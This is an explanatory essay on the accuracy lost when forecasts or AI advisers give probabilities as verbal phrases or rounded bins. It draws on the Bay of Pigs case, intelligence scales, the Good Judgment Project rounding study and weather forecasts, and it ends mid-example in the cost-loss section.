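# How much decision value is lost when AI systems speak in words instead of probabilities

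## What does a probability phrase leave out?

A probability phrase is a word or short phrase that stands for a probability, such as "likely", "almost certain" or "a slim chance". Doctors, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and AI systems use them constantly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) observes that someone who asks a chatbot whether a treatment will work will usually get a "likely" or a "possibly" instead of a percentage. An AI adviser is an AI system whose statements about likelihood inform someone's decision. If the adviser has grounds for 72% and says "likely", its user decides with less information than the adviser had, and may make a worse decision as a result.

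The usual cautionary example comes from 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of working, but their report said it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would understand this as "not too good". President Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs that April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on using numbers.

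The documents complicate this story. The Chiefs' paper, the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* of 3 February 1961, has since been published by the State Department. It contains no percentage; the 30% comes from a book that Wyden published in 1979. The paper also concerned a different landing site, near the port of Trinidad, about 100 miles from the Bay of Pigs. The CIA moved the landing in March, and the Chiefs thought the new site less promising. According to testimony in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the later inquiry, probably nobody told Kennedy this at the meeting where he approved the new plan. He also had other reasons to go ahead. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* mentions the belief that defeated exiles could join guerrillas in the mountains, the embarrassment of disbanding a force already in training,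 and a glowing telegram from the brigade's main military adviser four days before the landing. Nobody can know whether hearing "30%" would have stopped him.

It is also unclear which event the 30% referred to. In the memorandum's conclusions, "a fair chance" refers to the plan's "ultimate success". In an annex, the same words refer to one of three objectives, holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and set off uprisings. In the State Department's summary, the Chiefs' judgment is conditional on strong local support within the first two days. A careful adviser could have given each of these events a different probability, so the usefulness of a percentage depends on how well its event is described.

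### From estimate to decision

Advice about an uncertain event involves four steps. The adviser forms an estimate and expresses it, the reader interprets the expression, and somebody decides. In 1961 the estimate was 30%, and it was expressed as "a fair chance". The reader took that to mean better than even, and the decision was to go ahead.

Suppose an AI adviser is in the Chiefs' place, and a shop owner asks it whether a delivery will be late. The adviser estimates the chance at 72% and says "likely". A late delivery would cost her $1,000, and a $700 backup order would prevent the whole loss, so she should buy the backup if the chance of a late delivery is above 70%. That 70% is her action threshold, the probability above which a person should act, fixed by the cost of acting and the loss avoided. She should buy the backup based on the adviser's estimate.

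Suppose she knows that the adviser uses "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%. With no other information, her best guess is the middle of the range, 67.5%, and she doesn't buy. She has read the word exactly as the adviser intended, but she still suffers a rounding loss, because the adviser uses the same word for 72% and 58%.

Another owner with the same costs has never seen a list of what the adviser's words mean, and he takes "likely" to mean 80%. He buys, which happens to be right because the adviser's estimate is 72%. Had the estimate been 60%, the adviser would have used the same word, and the owner would have spent $700 to avoid an expected loss of $600. Interpretation loss occurs when a reader attaches a different number to a phrase than the adviser meant, and readers vary a good deal in the numbers they attach. The two losses can cancel in a single case, as they did with his 72% delivery,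 which is one reason anecdotes like the Bay of Pigs are poor evidence of the size of either.

Advisers also misstate their estimates on purpose. Teigen (2022) notes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that a doctor may soften the news by calling a tumour "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is. Many patients recognise this, but those who take her literally underestimate the probability that the tumour is malignant.

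Even a reader who gets the number right may act differently because of the wording. Teigen describes an experiment he ran with Brun, in which people advised a patient on a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" of it helping recommended the treatment, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. The researchers took both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. "Some possibility" directs attention to the treatment working and "quite uncertain" to its failing, and people seem to have taken the wording as a hint about what to do.

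So a phrase can carry a recommendation, which a number leaves out. This is useful if the adviser has one and knows enough about the patient to make it. An AI adviser that picks arbitrarily between the two phrases steers the patient unintentionally.

### How many phrases, how many bins

How much a phrase leaves out depends partly on how many phrases there are to choose from. Friedman and colleagues treat any vocabulary for uncertainty as a way of cutting the line from 0 to 100% into bins. A bin is a range of probabilities that all receive the same phrase or the same rounded number. Whole percentages make 101 bins. A verbal scale, meaning an official list that assigns each phrase a range of percentages, makes far fewer. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has one with seven. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts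 who express a likelihood must use one of these sets of terms:

| Phrase | Alternative | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | 3% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% |
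| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% |

The midpoints, which are not in ODNI's list, are the best guess of a reader who knows only the range. The ranges are narrow at the ends and wide at "likely" and "unlikely", where one word covers 25 percentage points. Neighbouring ranges share a border, so exactly 20% could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely", and no phrase covers 0 or 100%. The Chiefs' 30% would have been "unlikely", which Kennedy could hardly have read as encouragement.

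Analysts often use coarser terms, such as "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence. If these three terms divide the probability range equally, "high" covers everything from 67% up, with a midpoint of 83.3%. Verbs are even coarser. The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons included the claim "we assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents. A reader can gather from "we assess" that the claim is uncertain and more likely true than not, which in effect leaves two bins, one on each side of 50%. Agencies also don't always use a good scale when they have one. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included a seven-part scale, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments use none of its terms and instead use "high confidence" and "moderate confidence".

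Using fewer bins distorts some estimates more and others less. An estimate of 94% becomes 87.5% on ODNI's scale, 83.3% with three equal bins, and 75% with two, so the error grows as the bins get wider. But an estimate of 72% becomes 67.5% on ODNI's scale and 75% with two bins, so the two-bin value is closer to the original. Measuring the overall loss from using fewer bins requires scoring many forecasts against their outcomes and averaging the scores.

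### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated adviser gives 70%, about 70% happen.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that Bashar al-Assad loses Syria's presidency by the end of 2018 at 60%. If he goes, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If he stays, it is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. (He stayed.)

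One score tells us little, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. Over many forecasts the luck averages out. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating *q* when the chance is *p*, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A forecaster who wants a low score should therefore report exactly what she believes. If her number was right, rounding it adds the square of the shift to her expected score, so moving 60% to 50% adds 0.01. If her numbers were too extreme, moving them towards the middle of a bin could improve her score. We therefore need real forecasts to measure whether rounding hurts in practice, and by how much.

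A calibration check would not detect this loss. Suppose 100 events each have a 60% chance of happening and another 100 each have an 80% chance. An adviser who gives each event its own probability can expect a Brier score of 0.20. An adviser who gives all 200 a 70% chance is also perfectly calibrated, since about 140 will happen, but can expect a worse score of 0.21. The second adviser's users cannot tell which events are more likely.

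### A good estimate and a faithful expression

Whether an adviser's estimates are good is a separate question from whether its words preserve them, though people often confuse the two. If an AI adviser says "almost certainly" whenever its estimate is 95%, and those events happen only half the time, its wording conveys the estimates well but the estimates are bad. If the events do happen 95% of the time but the adviser calls them "possible", people relying on it can't tell from that word how likely it thinks they are, even though its estimates are good.

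*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that research on language model calibration has mainly tested whether a model's expressed confidence tracks correctness, not whether it reflects the model's internal confidence. Some researchers now study how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence, which they call faithful calibration. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961," which makes two assertions, the second less decisively than the first. For each assertion, the researchers compare the decisiveness of the wording with the model's internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for the whole answer is 1 minus the average gap.

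If the model is fully confident of both assertions and the "possibly" comes across as 0.5, the gaps are 0 and 0.5, and the score is 0.75. For comparison, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. Obama was born in 1961, but the score does not depend on whether the assertions are true. It uses decisiveness as people perceive it, so a low score can come from the model's choice of word or from how people interpret that word. The measure is useful for detecting a mismatch, but it cannot separate rounding loss from interpretation loss.

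Having an AI adviser say "72%" instead of "likely" supplies the missing information only if 72% is the estimate behind the word. Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found a persistent gap between the confidence language models state and the confidence that can be recovered from the probabilities they assign to possible next words. The stated confidence is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

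### Probability and confidence in its basis

A percentage also leaves out how good the grounds for an estimate are. "Confidence" can refer to this, though in everyday speech it often just means probability. Friedman and colleagues use the example of a fair coin, which most people would say with high confidence has a 50% chance of heads. They might also give 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with hardly any confidence. A single bet on heads is worth the same with either coin. The coins differ for someone who can toss the bent one a few times before betting, because her estimate may change a lot.

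ODNI asks analysts to address both matters but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Keeping the two apart has proved hard. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019, describes them as "separate but not separable". In the paper's invented example, an analyst could plausibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsense to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, since weak grounds cannot support near certainty. The paper also reports that ODNI's 2007 directive never defined confidence levels and that senior readers struggled to work out what they meant.

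*Words of Estimative Probability*, published by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent in 1964, describes a briefer who says "almost certainly" about the character of an airfield. The briefer has almost no evidence on whether its owners will lengthen the runways, and can say only "possible" or, more boldly, "probably". The weaker word goes with both a lower probability and thinner evidence, so a listener cannot tell how much of each it reflects.

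The Joint Chiefs' phrase "a fair chance" caused trouble, but they did distinguish their estimate from the evidence behind it. In the same memorandum, they admitted that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on "second and third hand reports", and they asked for a team of officers to assess the force in person. Three officers went to Guatemala, where the exiles were training, and the Chiefs passed on their findings in March. No one could have learned from "30%" alone that such a trip was worth making. An AI adviser that gives its user a probability of 72% also needs to explain what that estimate is based on.

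## How much accuracy did forecasters lose when their numbers were rounded?

Rounding a probability loses something only if the discarded detail was informative, and many people who work in intelligence doubt that it is. Mark Lowenthal's textbook for intelligence analysts asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction", and answers that the analyst is relying on gut feeling in both cases. If he is right, an adviser who says "likely" instead of "72%" leaves out only noise. Friedman and colleagues, who quote him, tested this claim because they knew of no earlier direct test.

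### The forecasts and the method

Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. The Good Judgment Project entered with a large pool of volunteers and won. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, whether China's economy would grow faster than a given rate in a given quarter, and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work in teams or alone. It also gave a random subset an hour of training on topics such as base rates and cognitive biases. At the end of each year it named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

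Friedman and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. This left 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, by 1,832 people on 380 questions. The researchers rounded each percentage to the midpoint of its bin and rescored the forecasts. They rounded forecasts on the border between two bins up or down at random.

They rounded the forecasts to four vocabularies: ODNI's 2015 scale with seven unequal bins, a National Intelligence Council scale with seven equal bins, three confidence levels, and the two bins implied by verbs like "we assess". The results include only rounding loss, not interpretation loss.

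Although there were nearly 900,000 forecasts, they are not 900,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hundreds of people answered the same questions, and if North Korea tests no bomb, everyone who gave it a low probability does well together. The researchers therefore took the question as their unit. For each question they averaged a group's Brier scores before and after rounding, and calculated the percentage change. If the average went from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error was 25%. They then took the mean and the median of these percentages across the questions:

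| Vocabulary | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI's 2015 scale (7 unequal bins) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 3 equal bins | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 2 equal bins | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Rounding raised the Brier score in every case, which means it made the forecasts less accurate. Going from seven bins to three or two raised the score far more than going from percentages to seven bins.

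The two seven-bin scales lose different amounts of accuracy because many forecasts were extreme, with 19% at exactly 0 or 100%. Rounding changes a forecast of 100% to about 93% with equal bins, but only to about 97% on ODNI's scale. Friedman and colleagues point out that ODNI's wide bins for "likely" and "unlikely" still make most forecasts less accurate, even though the average loss is smaller.

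Better forecasters lost more accuracy to rounding. Untrained people working alone had a mean loss of 15.0% with two bins, 5.9% with three, and 0.5% on both seven-bin scales (equal bins and ODNI's). Trained people in teams, who are probably closer to working analysts, had mean losses of 48.6% with two bins, 17.8% with three, 3.3% with seven equal bins, and 0.8% on ODNI's scale.

Nearly all these results are statistically significant, but in the published article the mean loss of 1.9% for all forecasters with seven equal bins is not distinguishable from zero, although the median loss of 1.2% is. Large changes on a few questions can make a mean uncertain even when scores on most questions get slightly worse. Mellers, a coauthor, marks the same 1.9% as highly significant in a set of slides, *Returns to Precision*. The article is safer to rely on. It supports the claim that seven equal bins made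 the typical question's score slightly worse, but it leaves the average loss uncertain.

### From percentages to Brier points

The 562% figure for superforecasters cannot be the amount by which their average score worsened. Their average score was 0.093, and a 562% increase would raise it to about 0.62. With only two bins, every forecast becomes either 25% or 75%, so even someone who was on the wrong side every time would score only 0.75², or 0.5625.

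The 562% figure is so high because it is an average of percentage increases, some of which start from a Brier score of almost zero. Suppose everyone gives an event a 97% chance and it happens. The Brier score is 0.0009, and rounding the forecasts to 75% raises it to 0.0625, an increase of more than 6,800%. Suppose there are also eleven harder questions, and rounding raises the score on each from 0.20 to 0.22, an increase of 10%. The mean of the twelve increases is about 580%, but the median is 10%, and the total score rises by only 13%. Superforecasters had many questions like the easy one, because they were often nearly certain and right.

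Measuring the loss in Brier points, the difference between the two scores, avoids this problem. If a forecaster's probability is correct, the expected loss from rounding it is the square of the shift, and the shift is at most half the width of the bin. The largest expected loss is therefore 0.005 with seven equal bins (a shift of 7.1 percentage points), 0.028 with three (16.7 points) and 0.0625 with two (25 points). Someone who says 100% and is right loses exactly these amounts. On ODNI's scale that person loses only about 0.001, but an estimate at the edge of "likely" shifts by 12.5 points, for an expected loss of 0.016.

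These limits apply to the expected loss, and the loss on a single forecast can be much larger. With seven equal bins, a forecast of 71% rounds to 64%. This worsens the score by 0.043 if the event happens and improves it by 0.091 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 71%, the expected loss is about 0.0045, which is within the limit.

Multiplying the median percentage loss by the median Brier score roughly estimates the typical loss in Brier points. The median score was 0.121 for all forecasters and 0.032 for superforecasters.

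| Vocabulary | Certain and correct forecast | Typical question, all forecasters | Typical question, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI's 2015 scale | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 7 equal bins | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.003 |
| 3 equal bins | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 2 equal bins | 0.0625 | 0.027 | 0.045 |

The products are approximate, because the question with the median score may not be the one with the median percentage change. They are still plausible. The superforecasters' losses with equal bins are 60% to 75% of what a certain and correct forecast loses, which is about what one would expect from people who were usually nearly certain and usually right.

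Converting the losses from percentages to points also shrinks the gap between superforecasters and forecasters in general. With equal bins, superforecasters lost about 20 times as much accuracy going by the mean percentages, but about twice as much in points. On ODNI's scale, they seem to have lost less than the others, because rounding to its narrow end bins hardly changes an extreme forecast.

An AI adviser whose estimates resembled these forecasters' would therefore lose very little accuracy by using a seven-phrase scale that its user knows, perhaps 0.001 to 0.003 Brier points per forecast. An adviser that only ever said "likely" or "unlikely" would lose at least ten times as much. These results don't show how much a loss of 0.001 matters to someone making a decision, or whether AI forecasts resemble those of superforecasters.

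### Where on the scale the loss occurs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precision helps only on easy questions, where forecasters can safely say 2% instead of 10%. They split the forecasts by size and rounded them to seven equal bins. They also repeated this with a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows mean losses, with medians in brackets. A minus sign means rounding improved the score.

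| Original forecast | All, Brier | Superforecasters, Brier | All, logarithmic | Superforecasters, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) | −1.1% (−7.5%) | 70.4% (55.0%) |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) | 3.5% (3.7%) | 9.9% (9.4%) |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) | 1.6% (1.7%) | 4.4% (3.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) | 0.9% (0.8%) | 1.2% (0.7%) |

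Rounding reduced accuracy all along the scale. The losses look largest near the ends when expressed as percentages, because expected Brier scores are lower there to begin with. With seven equal bins and forecasts spread evenly within a bin, rounding adds an average of about 0.0017 to the expected score, wherever the bin is. That is 0.7% of the expected score for a well-calibrated forecast of 50%, which is 0.25, and 2.6% of the expected score for one of 93%, which is about 0.065.

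The minus signs in the top row matter more. Forecasters in general did slightly better at the median, and clearly better under the logarithmic score, when the researchers pulled their most extreme estimates in towards 7% or 93%. The logarithmic score gives a very heavy penalty for being confident and wrong. Someone who said 99% gets −4.6 if the event fails to happen, and rounding to 93% cuts this to −2.6. If the event does happen, rounding costs only 0.06. So rounding pays as soon as forecasts of 99% fail more than about 3% of the time. (The score is minus infinity for a forecast of 100% that fails, so the researchers changed 100% to 99% and 0 to 1% before scoring.)

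Some of ordinary forecasters' estimates near the ends of the probability scale, then, were overconfident, and rounding happened to correct this. Rounding did not help superforecasters in the same way. Under the logarithmic score, their mean loss at the ends was large but not statistically significant, while their median loss was large and significant.

However, rounding is a crude way to correct overconfidence, because it also erases real differences between forecasts. If events an adviser rates 99% likely happen 95% of the time, and those it rates 90% likely happen 87% of the time, its user can read 99% as 95% and 90% as 87%. Rounding to seven equal bins would turn both forecasts into 93%. An overconfident AI adviser might look better after rounding, but recalibrating its numbers would serve its users better.

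Friedman and colleagues also checked whether their findings depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. They excluded 109,240 forecasts that were both extreme (5% or less, or 95% or more) and made within two weeks of the question closing, then divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. The findings were much the same in each group. A question's topic and region also did little to predict how much precision it could support.

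### How many bins could forecasters tell apart?

Friedman and colleagues measured how finely people could usefully divide the probability scale. They found the smallest number of bins to which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average across 375 questions was 6.1 bins, and it was more than seven on 42% of them. When they calculated the number for each forecaster, the average for superforecasters was 11.3 bins. The study's regression implies about 3.6 for a man of average age and average skill who was never a superforecaster.

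Skill was one of the best predictors of the number of bins. A Brier score one standard deviation better went with 1.6 to 1.8 more bins, and being a superforecaster went with another 5.5 to 7.7. Each standard deviation increase in the number of questions answered went with about one more bin. The hour of training went with about 0.65 of a bin, and working in a team with about half a bin. The project assigned training and teams at random, so they probably caused these gains. Revising forecasts often may have helped too, but the evidence for this was weaker.

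Numeracy, education, abstract reasoning and three measures of thinking style did not predict how much accuracy forecasters lost to rounding. This is encouraging for organisations that worry about analysts who are bad at maths. But the regressions held forecasting skill constant, so they show only that numerate people could not divide the probability scale more finely than equally skilled people who were less numerate. Numeracy may still help people become skilled, since earlier research cited in the paper links skill to numeracy and education.

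The measure also depends on how many questions a forecaster answered. It is the number of bins at which rounding no longer causes a detectable loss of accuracy, and more data make smaller losses detectable. A forecaster who answered 300 questions will therefore tend to be assigned more bins than an equally good one who answered 50. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the effect of practice is due to this.

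Other work from the same project found no significant loss of accuracy when ordinary forecasters' numbers were rounded to the nearest 10 percentage points. Superforecasters did lose significantly at that level, but not at the nearest 5. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks a type 2 error, the failure to detect an effect that exists, explains the ordinary forecasters' result much better than the idea that their second digit is worthless.

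A rough calculation supports him. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's estimates fall evenly between 65% and 75%, rounding them all to 70% causes an expected loss of about 0.0008 per question. But on a typical question, the effect of rounding varies by about 0.026 in either direction, depending on whether the event happens. Even after averaging over 380 questions, the standard error would be 0.0014, which is larger than the loss. A test on all the tournament's questions would therefore usually miss the loss, even though this forecaster's second digit is informative by construction.

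Lewis adds that the detected losses grow steadily as rounding gets coarser and forecasters get better, which is what we would expect if small losses are present everywhere but hard to detect. The alternative is that people can distinguish only a fixed number of probability levels and gain more levels as they improve, which he finds implausible. Someone torn between 10% and 15% who leans towards 10% might sensibly say 12%, and rounding removes that lean. Superforecasters often give such in-between numbers, and if these were only noise, this would be one of the few things they do worse than everyone else.

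He overstates his case in saying that rounding "definitely shouldn't increase" accuracy, because it did so for ordinary forecasters' extreme estimates. His point about information is stronger. Rounding can improve a badly calibrated number without adding any knowledge, and the user could improve it at least as much by recalibrating.

People have also overstated the evidence in the other direction. *Superforecasting*, a popular book by Tetlock and Gardner, claims that superforecasters lose accuracy even when their forecasts are rounded to the nearest 5 points (quoted in Econlib 2015). Lewis reads the project's papers as showing no significant loss at that level. Rounding to the nearest 5 points probably does cause a small loss, but the book presents that loss as an established finding.

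Of the forecasts, 49% were already multiples of 10 percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of 5, so rounding to the nearest 5 points would leave about three quarters of them unchanged. This limits how much lost accuracy anyone could have detected.

### Is rounding a good test of precision?

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, thinks rounding is the wrong method altogether. One complaint is that bins of equal width put 96% and 99.99999% as close together as 51% and 55%, even though the odds of the first pair are much further apart. An event with a 96% chance fails to happen one time in 25, and one with a 99.99999% chance one time in ten million.

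The Brier score barely penalises small errors in probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who says 96% when the true probability is 99.99999% has an expected loss of only 0.0016. But if those were probabilities of a safe flight, the difference would matter enormously to someone deciding whether to board the aeroplane. We can therefore learn little from the tournament results about how much vague language harms decisions about very rare disasters.

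Rounding also produces erratic results in small samples. With three bins, a forecast of 75% becomes 83.3%, and if the event happens, the forecaster's score improves by luck. When niplav rounded sets of four invented forecasts, the scores rose and fell unpredictably as the rounding got coarser. They were steadier in a set of 2,000, where the lucky and unlucky shifts mostly cancelled. This problem should affect the Good Judgment Project's data much less, because it covers 380 questions with hundreds of people answering each. Very coarse rounding also pulls every forecast towards 50%, which improves the scores of people who do worse than chance.

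The proposed replacement adds random noise to the forecasts and measures how much it takes to make the score noticeably worse. It adds the noise to the logarithm of the odds, so the same amount moves a forecast of 50% much further than one of 99.9%. The less noise it takes, the more precise the forecasts were. On real data, this method gave 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's survey forecasts, 1.28 for its prediction markets, and 1.32 and 1.19 for the public forecasting sites PredictionBook and Metaculus, respectively.

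These numbers are hard to use, partly because they depend on what counts as "noticeably worse". niplav set that threshold at a change of 0.01 in the logarithmic score and concedes that it is probably arbitrary. More importantly, rounding is a better way than adding noise to measure what a particular vocabulary loses, because an adviser who says "likely" merges 58% with 72%, just as rounding does. Noise may still be the better way to measure how fine a forecaster's judgment is.

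The most important reservation Friedman and colleagues raise is that nobody in the tournament forecast in words. The project did not assign some people to percentages and others to phrases, so the results show the effect of rounding an existing number. People who know they will have to give a percentage may think harder about it, in which case working in words from the start would do more harm than rounding does. Or they may waste effort on false detail. The researchers reply that an analyst has to place a judgment on the number line before she can choose the right phrase from an official scale. That is reasonable for an analyst who follows the scale, but less so for one who writes "a fair chance" because it sounds right.

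They also explain why a simple experiment would not settle this. If a forecaster says "high confidence" and the event happens, we can't tell whether her forecast was better or worse than another person's 80%, because she might have meant 70% or 90%. Scoring her words would require assigning them a number, and the choice of number would affect the score.

The questions had to close while the study was running, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Many decisions depend on events years away, for which precision may be worth much less. The questions were also all about the future, whereas doctors and intelligence analysts often have to judge what is already the case, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a country has a weapons programme. The researchers expect such judgments to be easier than predictions and to benefit more from precision, but they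 had no data on them.

Finally, the forecasters were volunteers. More than half had completed postgraduate training, and people who choose to make dozens of forecasts about foreign politics are probably keener than most. It is somewhat reassuring that the loss from rounding was not linked to education or numeracy, but that comparison was only among volunteers, and a random sample of professional analysts could still differ from them.

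### The same loss in weather forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a comparison in which a machine produces the probabilities. Doblas-Reyes, Coelho and Stephenson (2008) studied seasonal forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in *How much does simplification of probability forecasts reduce forecast quality?* The centre runs a model of the atmosphere and ocean several times from slightly different starting points. If 8 of 11 runs have an unusually warm summer, the forecast probability of one is 8/11, or 73%. With 11 runs, there are twelve possible probabilities, from 0/11 to 11/11.

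Like many forecasters, the centre grouped its probabilities into categories before showing them to users. Its maps used seven categories, with the top one covering 70% to 100%. To measure the effect of grouping, the researchers used forecasts of the probability that a summer in the tropics would be among the warmest third, covering 1981 to 2005. They tested groupings with two to twelve categories.

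They measured quality with the Brier skill score, which is the proportion by which a forecast improves on always stating the historical frequency. The score was 0.109 with all twelve probabilities, 17% lower with five categories, and 56% lower with two. Calibration hardly changed, and most of the loss was in resolution, the ability to separate occasions when the event is more likely from those when it is less likely.

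The 56% fall sounds much worse than anything that happened to ordinary forecasters in the tournament because it is a percentage of a small amount of skill. A forecaster who always says one third for an event that happens a third of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.222. A skill score of 0.109 means a Brier score of about 0.198. Losing 56% of that skill, as happened with two categories, raises the Brier score by about 0.014, or 7%. With five categories the rise is about 0.004, or 2%. Rounding to two categories added fewer points to the Brier score for the weather forecasts than for the typical tournament question.

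This way of counting may be more relevant to users, because someone who already knows the historical frequency gains only the improvement over it. In this example, the full set of probabilities was detectably better than the historical frequency, but with fewer than seven categories the advantage was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error were very wide, so the simplified forecasts may still have been useful, but 25 years of data were not enough to show it.

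Doblas-Reyes and colleagues assigned each category the average of its forecasts, whereas Friedman and colleagues mostly used the midpoint. When Doblas-Reyes and colleagues tried midpoints, the skill score was better than for the original probabilities, but the lost resolution was not restored. The score improved because their model was overconfident and the midpoints happened to move its forecasts in the right direction, much as rounding did for ordinary forecasters' extreme estimates. Friedman and colleagues also tried averages, and their findings held up.

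### Is a loss this small worth avoiding?

When ordinary forecasters' numbers are rounded to a seven-phrase scale, the loss of accuracy is tiny, both as a percentage and in points. One could argue that this loss doesn't matter, because if a decision depends on whether the chance is 10% or 12%, the estimate was too unreliable to support the decision.

Lewis discusses a charity officer who is deciding whether to fund famine prevention in South Sudan and guesses that the chance of famine is 12%. If rounding that to 10% would change her decision, the guess is important and she should spend more time on it. If she has no more time, she should still use 12%, because it is her best estimate. Rounding also affects later calculations, since anything she multiplies by 10% instead of 12% comes out a sixth too low, however unsure she was of the 12%.

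Still, his argument shows only that the unrounded number is better on average, "if only fractionally". He accepts that precision is sometimes pointless, and that a friend going into town can say she will be back in about a quarter of an hour. The Brier score doesn't distinguish her case from the charity officer's, because it penalizes a shift of two percentage points equally whether or not it would have changed what anyone did.

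## When does a less precise probability lead to a worse decision?

An imprecise probability harms its user only if it changes what she does. This depends on the size of the error and her action threshold. Meteorologists worked out the connection decades ago, because farmers, road crews and airlines use the same forecasts to make very different decisions.

### The cost-loss model

In the cost-loss model, a user can pay C to avoid losing L if an event happens. When the event has probability *p*, she loses *p*L on average without protection. She should therefore pay for protection when *p*L is greater than C, that is, when *p* is greater than C/L. For the shop owner who could spend $700 to avoid a $1,000 loss, this threshold is 70%.

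In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks traces this version of the model to a 1950 paper by Thompson. Ångström and Bilham had analysed a similar problem for yes-or-no forecasts in 1922.

The model assumes that protection works completely and that the user cares only about her average expense. *Predictability and economic value* relaxes both assumptions. If protection is only partial, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting prevents. If a late delivery would still cost the shop owner $100 after she had bought the backup, her threshold would be 700/900, or 78%. Someone who is averse to risk, as Richardson thinks most people probably are, will act at a lower probability than the costs alone imply. Both cases still have a threshold, so the rest of the argument holds, though a risk-averse user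 loses welfare and not simply money.

### On which side of the threshold?

Suppose the adviser's estimate is *p*, the user relies on a rounded value *r*, and her threshold for acting is *t*. If *p* and *r* are on the same side of *t*, she makes the same decision with either number, so she loses nothing from the rounding. Similarly, a score based on a single threshold cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of it, even if they are far apart (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining probabilities from two sources. Given 30% and 80%, a plain average yields 55% and a formula for independent events yields 86%, but someone with a threshold of 50% would act in either case.

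If *t* lies between *p* and *r*, she makes the wrong choice. When *r* is below *t*, she goes unprotected and faces an expected loss of *p*L, although protection would have cost only *t*L. When *r* is above *t*, she pays *t*L to avoid a smaller expected loss of *p*L. Either way her regret, the expected amount she loses by using the rounded number instead of the adviser's own, is L times the distance between *p* and *t*.

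Two cases on ODNI's seven-phrase scale show that the size of the rounding error may matter little. In both, the event would cost $1 million without protection.

In one case the adviser's estimate is 78% and protection costs $600,000, so the threshold for protecting is 60%. The adviser says "likely", which the user reads as 67.5%, the middle of the range. That is 10.5 percentage points below the estimate but still above the threshold, so she protects herself, as she would have done at 78%, and her regret is zero.

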